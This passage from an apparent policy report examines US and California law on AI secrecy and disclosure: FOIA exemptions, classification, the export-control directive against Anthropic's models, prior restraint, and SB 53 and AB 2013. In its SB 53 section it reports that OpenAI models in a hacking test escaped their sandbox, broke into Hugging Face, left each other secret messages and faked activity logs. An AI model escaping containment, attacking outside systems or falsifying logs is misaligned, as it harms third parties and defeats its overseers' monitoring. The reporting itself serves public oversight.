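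Exemption 5 also fits the framework badly, because it does not generally cover final decisions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". He also said the agencies involved do not have executive privilege. That is too broad as a general rule, because some papers agencies prepare for the President can be privileged, and the government claimed presidential communications as one of its grounds.

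The White House called the framework complete on August 3, and officials were clearing trusted partners for a covered model as late as September 17. These facts weaken any argument that the framework is still evolving, though Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the version that companies saw on August 4 as a draft and could not establish whether it was final. The government would also struggle to present the framework as an internal memo, because it had shared it with companies that had their own interests in its terms.

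### Can officials classify a record after someone requests it?

The framework's secrecy may therefore depend on Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, and Protect Democracy relied on that statement when it limited its request to unclassified material. In October the government claimed that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

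An agency may classify a record after receiving a FOIA request for it. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 general order on classification, allows this if the government has not officially released the information to the public. The information must meet the usual standards for classification, and the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision. The agency must also consider each document separately. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

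Bot Mutiny does not give the date when officials classified the framework, so it is unclear whether this procedure applied. Officials may have classified the document after August 3. Or it may always have contained something classified, such as the threshold for covered models, and the White House official may have been imprecise. The second explanation would justify withholding the classified passage, but the government would still have to explain why it could not release the rest of the seven pages.

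The government's phrase, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, matches neither the 2009 order's test for top secret information ("exceptionally grave damage") nor its test for secret information ("serious damage"). This may be careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask when officials classified each record and at what level.

The August briefings do not settle whether officials can keep the framework secret, because officials can share classified information with company staff who have clearances, and leaks to reporters do not declassify it. Their claim would be much stronger if they used secure channels and cleared recipients. But if they showed the framework to people without clearances, or named trusted partners in ordinary emails, they would have trouble explaining why the same information was too dangerous to release to a nonprofit that asked for it.

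### Security and accountability

There is a reasonable security case for keeping parts of the programme secret. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets, since each partner may have early access to a model with advanced hacking abilities and some probably have weaker security than the developer. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. Developers might also be less willing to take part in a voluntary review if their customers' names became public.

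Many critics accept a secret benchmark but object to a secret procedure. One told The Daily Signal that there was no good reason "to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that companies cannot find out why officials excluded them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the review to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" for rules on such an important technology.

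Some critics also fear corruption. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory powers to make companies compete for favourable treatment. Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, says in his declaration that reporters cannot find out whether officials have favoured political allies in granting access, but he does not claim that they have. Reporters don't know which companies take part or what the criteria are, and their sources inside those companies are under pressure to keep the terms confidential.

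Besides setting a procedure for requesting records, FOIA has a rule against secret regulation. Agencies must publish their general policies and rules in the Federal Register, and may not penalise anyone for breaking an unpublished rule without actual notice of it. The government can answer that a voluntary framework is not binding, and that the publication rule has the same exemptions as the rest of the Act. This answer is less convincing if a company that declines the review has to expect export controls, which is why the June directive matters so much to the critics.

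Congress may see the framework before the public does. FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, and committees can issue subpoenas. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Democrat Lori Trahan, who criticised the White House in August for blocking the framework's release, is rewriting a bill that would put frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led federal framework.

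### What secrecy means for smaller developers

Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting. Nolan added Google to the list, and one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. The accounts may describe different sessions, since Axios reported several meetings that day. Companies that were not invited did not learn the terms.

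The invited companies can plan a launch around a 30-day review and prepare the logs and secure storage it requires. A company outside the process doesn't know whether its next model would be covered or what the company would have to hand over. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that such companies might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. That would also hurt the government, which would test fewer models.

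Smaller developers and those that release open models also told Nolan that the process could strengthen the largest companies. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, although the government has not said that a review amounts to approval. Others see an advantage for companies trying to catch up, since those left out of the framework face fewer obstacles. Axios reported that many developers of less advanced systems would probably be left out.

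These are mostly predictions that companies and their advocates made in the first days after the meeting, and none of them cited a sale or customer already lost because of the framework. The advantage to trusted partners seems more concrete. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model early can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems before its competitors can do the same. Those competitors cannot apply for the same access if they don't know the criteria.

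Opposition to the secrecy crosses party lines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome AI regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, is just as critical. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

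### The government's testing centre stops publishing

The government's AI testing center, CAISI, has also stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

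Some critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that would embarrass the industry. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press gives no official reason for the halt in publication. Staff departures and the lack of a permanent director could explain it even if nobody ordered the results kept secret, but either way outside researchers don't get them. Jake Taylor, whom Hendrix credits with establishing the centre, argued in August that the government should develop public, standardised testing tools, and that the value of trusted, independent tests outweighs the risk of helping adversaries.

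People can still use FOIA to request the centre's unpublished evaluations and its copies of any White House instructions. FOIA may not cover the White House's own notes on the findings if they belong to an office that only advises the President.

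## Can a government make private AI research secret?

The US government has no general power to make a private company's AI research secret. It has five narrower powers: classification, the nuclear-secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act, secrecy orders on patent applications, export controls, and the terms of its own contracts. A company that pays for its own research, does not work on nuclear weapons, and never applies for a patent avoids most of them. Export controls are harder to avoid, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models.

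### Classification and nuclear data

Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. An authorised official must also identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The subjects they can classify include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, a category broad enough to cover much AI research. But even defence contractors can generally keep their independent research unclassified if they did it without access to related classified information, unless the government first acquires an ownership interest in it.

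Classification applies to AI research mainly when the government pays for the work, supplies secret material for it or receives the results. If federal testers find that a model can help someone attack a weapons system, they can classify that finding but can't use it to classify the weights on the developer's servers.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, data can be secret without an official classifying them first. The Act's category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material these weapons need, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The data stay in the category until the government removes them. Lawyers call such data "born secret", and the definition makes no exception for data that a private person works out from public sources. The government can ask a court to stop a disclosure,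 and someone who discloses the data with reason to believe the disclosure will harm the United States can go to prison.

If a model produced a workable nuclear bomb design, the design might be restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act even though no official had ever seen it. It is unclear whether the model's weights would also count. The Act doesn't cover ordinary training methods or a model's abilities in hacking or biology, and Congress has not created an equivalent category for AI.

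### Patents and contracts

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head believes that publication might harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in the work. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Several thousand orders are in force. The penalty for violating an order is up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device. The government withdrew the order after protests.

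This power depends on someone applying for a patent. Patenting an invention normally makes it public, so a company that relies on trade secrecy has good reason not to apply, and the Act will rarely affect its algorithmic secrets.

The government can also require secrecy by contract. A standard Pentagon clause bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without approval, unless the information is already public or comes from approved fundamental research. Courts enforce such promises strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had published without the review he had agreed to, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

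These terms bind a company only if it accepts them, and they cover only work connected to the contract. But refusing a large customer can hurt a company's business. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic earlier in 2026 in a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon tried to label the company a "supply chain risk".

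### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods. Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. If the Commerce Department required a licence for a training method, a developer might have to keep the method from many of its own researchers. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and could make it harder for US companies to recruit abroad.

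The main limit is that the regulations exclude published information and widely disseminated software, so a model whose weights anyone can download would normally fall outside them. This gives developers an odd incentive to release their weights, because a company that keeps them on its own servers is easier to control than one that has released them. The exclusion is less useful to a developer before publication, when the government can still try to impose a licence requirement.

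The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make private AI research secret by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public notice or comment. BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, days after releasing Fable 5 to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) and Protect Democracy both report that the company had ninety minutes to comply. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned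 both models off for everyone.

Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave a reason. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said such assessments came from CAISI and that other departments had not needed to review the letter.

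Anthropic's account was very different. The company said officials had described only one narrow method, asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had done so only verbally. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic argued other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic added that banning every model with a flaw of this kind would stop nearly all new releases. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation that Kessler mentioned to judge between these accounts.

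The legal basis was also disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted every foreign national. He also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

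The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But the essay points out that engineers can also work backwards from a program's object code, its machine-readable form, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that code.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible. Weights are clearly technology, and some of a model's answers might be too, if they contained information needed to build controlled hacking tools. Neither argument easily supports the whole order, because ordinary users never receive the weights, and Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers.

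Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the procedure as well. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law on emerging technology requires. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

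On June 26 the department let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again after Anthropic had addressed the risks, according to a letter from Lutnick described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Lutnick said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued over the ban on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the government's reading of the law (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane).

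The directive took a product away from its users but did not forbid Anthropic from publishing research about the product. The company announced the order the same day. Still, officials now have an effective threat even if their legal theory is weak, because few companies can withstand having their best model offline during a lawsuit. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary review set up by Executive Order 14409.

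### Can the government stop a publication?

The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to block a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. The government did so temporarily in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction. He found that the article contained restricted data and that, although it was not a do-it-yourself guide, it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner. He thought the potential harm was grave enough to justify an exception to the usual rule against prior restraint.

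The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. *The Progressive* published the article that November, and no appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had devised, but export rules required him to get a licence first. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the trial judge found that the rules restrained scholars' most common activities, including teaching and speaking at conferences. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote for a divided Ninth Circuit panel that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The panel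 treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to explain and test their ideas, but left open whether object code could be expression too.

*Bernstein* isn't binding either, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which then became moot. Other courts have since disagreed about how far the principle goes. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code in general. A year later the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

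The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026, in a case about files for 3D-printed guns. It held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The publisher of the gun files has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

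A paper that explains a training method would have the strongest protection under these cases because it is ordinary scientific speech. Requiring researchers to get a licence before publishing it would have the same defects as the rule in *Bernstein*. The government could rely on *Progressive* only if it showed a similarly grave and specific danger. A method for cheaper training would probably not meet that standard, even if it were worth billions to a rival. The government would also have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on.

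Weights are harder to classify as speech because they resemble object code. Computers use them to perform tasks, and people can't read them as they read source code. A developer could argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study and test their work, which might satisfy even the Third Circuit. Courts could still uphold a restriction aimed at dangerous abilities rather than ideas, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program.

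All of this matters only if someone wants to publish. A developer that agrees with officials about secrecy has no reason to sue. Its employees might disagree, but their contracts usually forbid them to disclose its methods anyway.

### A secured national project

The government would have far more control if it ran the research itself or paid companies to do it under government security. The work would then be produced by or for the government, so officials could classify it and refuse FOIA requests under Exemption 1. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* that private labs could not protect their secrets from foreign states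 and that the government would eventually take charge.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at a few sites with extensive security controls. The security argument is fairly strong. Belfield noted that no company then met even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to withstand a hostile state. A few guarded sites are easier to protect than many corporate offices, and the government can vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can.

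Belfield also expects a joint project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single state or by large technology companies. He assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and concedes that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made the largest facilities less important.

Critics object that secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. Secret projects usually divide work into compartments, so each person learns only what the job requires. This limits what one spy can steal, but it can hide dangers from the staff. During the Manhattan Project, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant stored material in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, because security rules had kept them from learning the relevant physics. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that visitors from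 Los Alamos spotted the danger and the plant became safe only after they explained it to the staff. A compartmented AI project could have the same problem if the people training a model didn't know what its testers had found.

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In early 1960 US intelligence agencies projected well over a hundred Soviet missiles by mid-1961, and the Air Force expected more. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap". Photographs from secret U-2 flights had shown no sign of a large deployment, but President Eisenhower would not reveal them, though they were his best evidence against his critics. By September 1961, with satellite photographs available, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the Soviet Union probably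 had only four.

Soviet secrecy and boasting caused much of the error, and secret US satellites helped correct it, so the episode is a poor argument against all secrecy. On the American side, the damage came from withholding reassuring evidence from most of the people debating the threat, while the Air Force had an interest in high estimates. The people running a secret AI project would have a similar interest in believing that a foreign competitor was close behind. Today outsiders can check some such claims by reading published papers and testing models. If both countries moved their best work into classified projects, legislators would have to rely mainly on estimates from officials whose budgets depended on the threat.

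## What must AI companies publish, and what may they hold back?

FOI laws apply only to public bodies, so legislators who want information from private AI developers have to require it directly. California was the first state to do this for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act requires developers to publish some safety information and send other information to the state in confidence. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

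SB 53 follows the approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes this approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. SB 53 contains much more on companies' practices and disclosures than on public checks.

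### What SB 53 makes public

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a frontier model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its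 developer's or user's control.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from models it uses internally. California lets each company choose its own thresholds, but the company must then comply with them. It can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

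Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product description, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can put this information in its system card, the technical document that most large developers were already issuing with each new model.

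In either document, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the information away, and it must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 has no procedure for challenging a redaction, so a Californian who doubts one can only complain to the attorney general. By contrast, a judge can make a federal agency justify each record it withholds in a Vaughn index.

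The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had placed the coding model in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, compared the release with OpenAI's published framework and concluded that the company had skipped safeguards the framework required for such models. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

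OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and its tests suggested that this one could not. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both documents. But it could not establish whether the accusation was true, because that depended on internal tests and the judgement of OpenAI's own experts. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this difficulty, objecting that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

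### What only the state receives

Two kinds of report go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) instead of the public. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

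The legislature considered making more of this public. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists late changes that removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 exempts both kinds of report, as well as employees' whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act, the state's FOI law. This is a much stronger protection than companies get under FOIA, where an agency has to justify each passage it withholds, because nobody in California has to decide whether a particular page of an incident report is a trade secret. The exemption lists only the reports, though, so people could still ask for the office's own correspondence about them, subject to the Act's other exemptions.

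| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Company may redact, with an explanation |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | The public | Company may redact, with an explanation |
| Summaries of risk assessments for a new model | Large frontier developers | The public | Company may redact, with an explanation |
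| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers; anyone else may also file one | OES | Exempt from records requests |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | OES staff who need to know | Exempt from records requests |
| Annual summary of incidents, from January 2027 | OES | The legislature and governor | Anonymised and aggregated, with sensitive details removed |

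OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. Most people will have to rely on an annual summary, which OES must produce starting January 1, 2027. The summary must leave out company names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

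Confidentiality probably makes companies report more frankly, and it keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws. But only a few companies are large enough to fall under the full law, and serious incidents should be rare. If OES receives one or two reports in a year, it may have to remove nearly every useful detail to keep readers from identifying the company. If it receives none, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no incidents or whether some occurred but didn't meet the definition.

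New York's RAISE Act similarly requires frontier developers to disclose how they reduce catastrophic risks, and exempts trade secrets. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) noted that New York's draft let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted framework, while California's gave officials no such right. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the California law before it passed.

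### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

In the summer of 2026, an incident at OpenAI tested the reporting rules. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to spread through OpenAI's research network to a computer connected to the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test.

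Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI only afterwards traced the attack to its own testing, and disclosed this on July 21. If OpenAI had stayed silent, people would still have known that an automated attacker took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, but they might not have learned that the attacker was OpenAI's.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an OES official, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quoted an OES spokesperson as saying the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

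SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three clearly don't fit. Stealing or tampering with a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind, which is closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and arguably a hacking test is not designed to make models deceive the company running it. About two weeks after Snow testified, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings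 that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A report to OES would have been confidential anyway, and the incident would have appeared publicly only in a summary due the following year, without OpenAI's name. The public learned far more from the two companies' own statements and from the investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which OpenAI had voluntarily allowed.

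OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. It covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although the company acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore report that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but not whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation and may be able to ask about that.

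Other cases came out in similar ways. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems, and Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

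### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's August 21 request that California amend SB 53. The amended law would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen their defences against models that try to get around internal controls.

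The Hugging Face attack would have met this definition. A model that escaped onto the internet without entering anyone else's systems probably would not. The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had disclosed a case like that, in which an unreleased model left its isolated environment and posted on GitHub, where programmers share code. The quoted request is also for monitoring and does not mention telling the public. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for more on August 3, calling for AI companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents.

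The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* collected reactions to OpenAI's request. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, welcomed it because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release. A Business Insider writer saw it as partly marketing, since OpenAI could advertise how good its models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Accounts also differ on how far the company had moved. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) sees a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but never mentioned SB 53.

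A broader law has drawbacks. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 because it leaves companies room to experiment and bases its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. If developers had to report every sandbox failure, OES would have to sort through many trivial reports, and companies might test their models less aggressively to avoid the paperwork. But a model attacking another company has been a demonstrated risk since July, so at least a narrow amendment seems justified by the Reason Foundation's own standard. For example, the law could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission.

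OpenAI made its request near the end of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that the changes might not pass in time. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California would need to improve.

### The trade-secret objection

Companies have little reason to challenge SB 53 in court over trade secrets, because the law lets them redact those secrets. AB 2013 has no trade-secret exception. Since January 1, 2026, it has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data. The requirement also covers systems released as far back as January 2022.

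The summary must address 12 topics, including where the data came from, how many data points there are, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Companies have answered in very general terms. In its summary, OpenAI names broad categories such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator could not use this summary to find out whether OpenAI had trained a model on her drawings.

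xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025. Its main claim is that California is taking its property. Since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), courts have treated trade secrets as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys a secret by making the owner publish it. xAI says its choice of datasets and the way it uses them are secrets of this kind.

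The company makes this claim in two forms. The first is that the law appropriates its secrets outright, as if the state had built a road across its land. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won that argument about trade secrets. The second, more conventional form is that the law regulates the secrets so severely that the regulation amounts to a taking. Courts decide claims of this second kind by weighing the economic damage, the rule's public purpose, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

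xAI's difficulty is that AB 2013 asks for so little detail. Hattingh gives the example of a developer with an unusually efficient rule for filtering data. It could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. xAI replied on appeal that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, and much less so for a statement that the company uses public web pages. Its strongest point may be that the law applies to models it had already released, since it can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of California.

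xAI also objects that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like those on a label, and need only pass an easier test. It says buyers can use them to compare systems and judge where a model's biases might come from. A third claim is that the law is too vague to follow.

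In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in central California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" and had not shown what was special about its own data (quoted in Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* and Bloomberg Law). He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test he thought California would probably pass.

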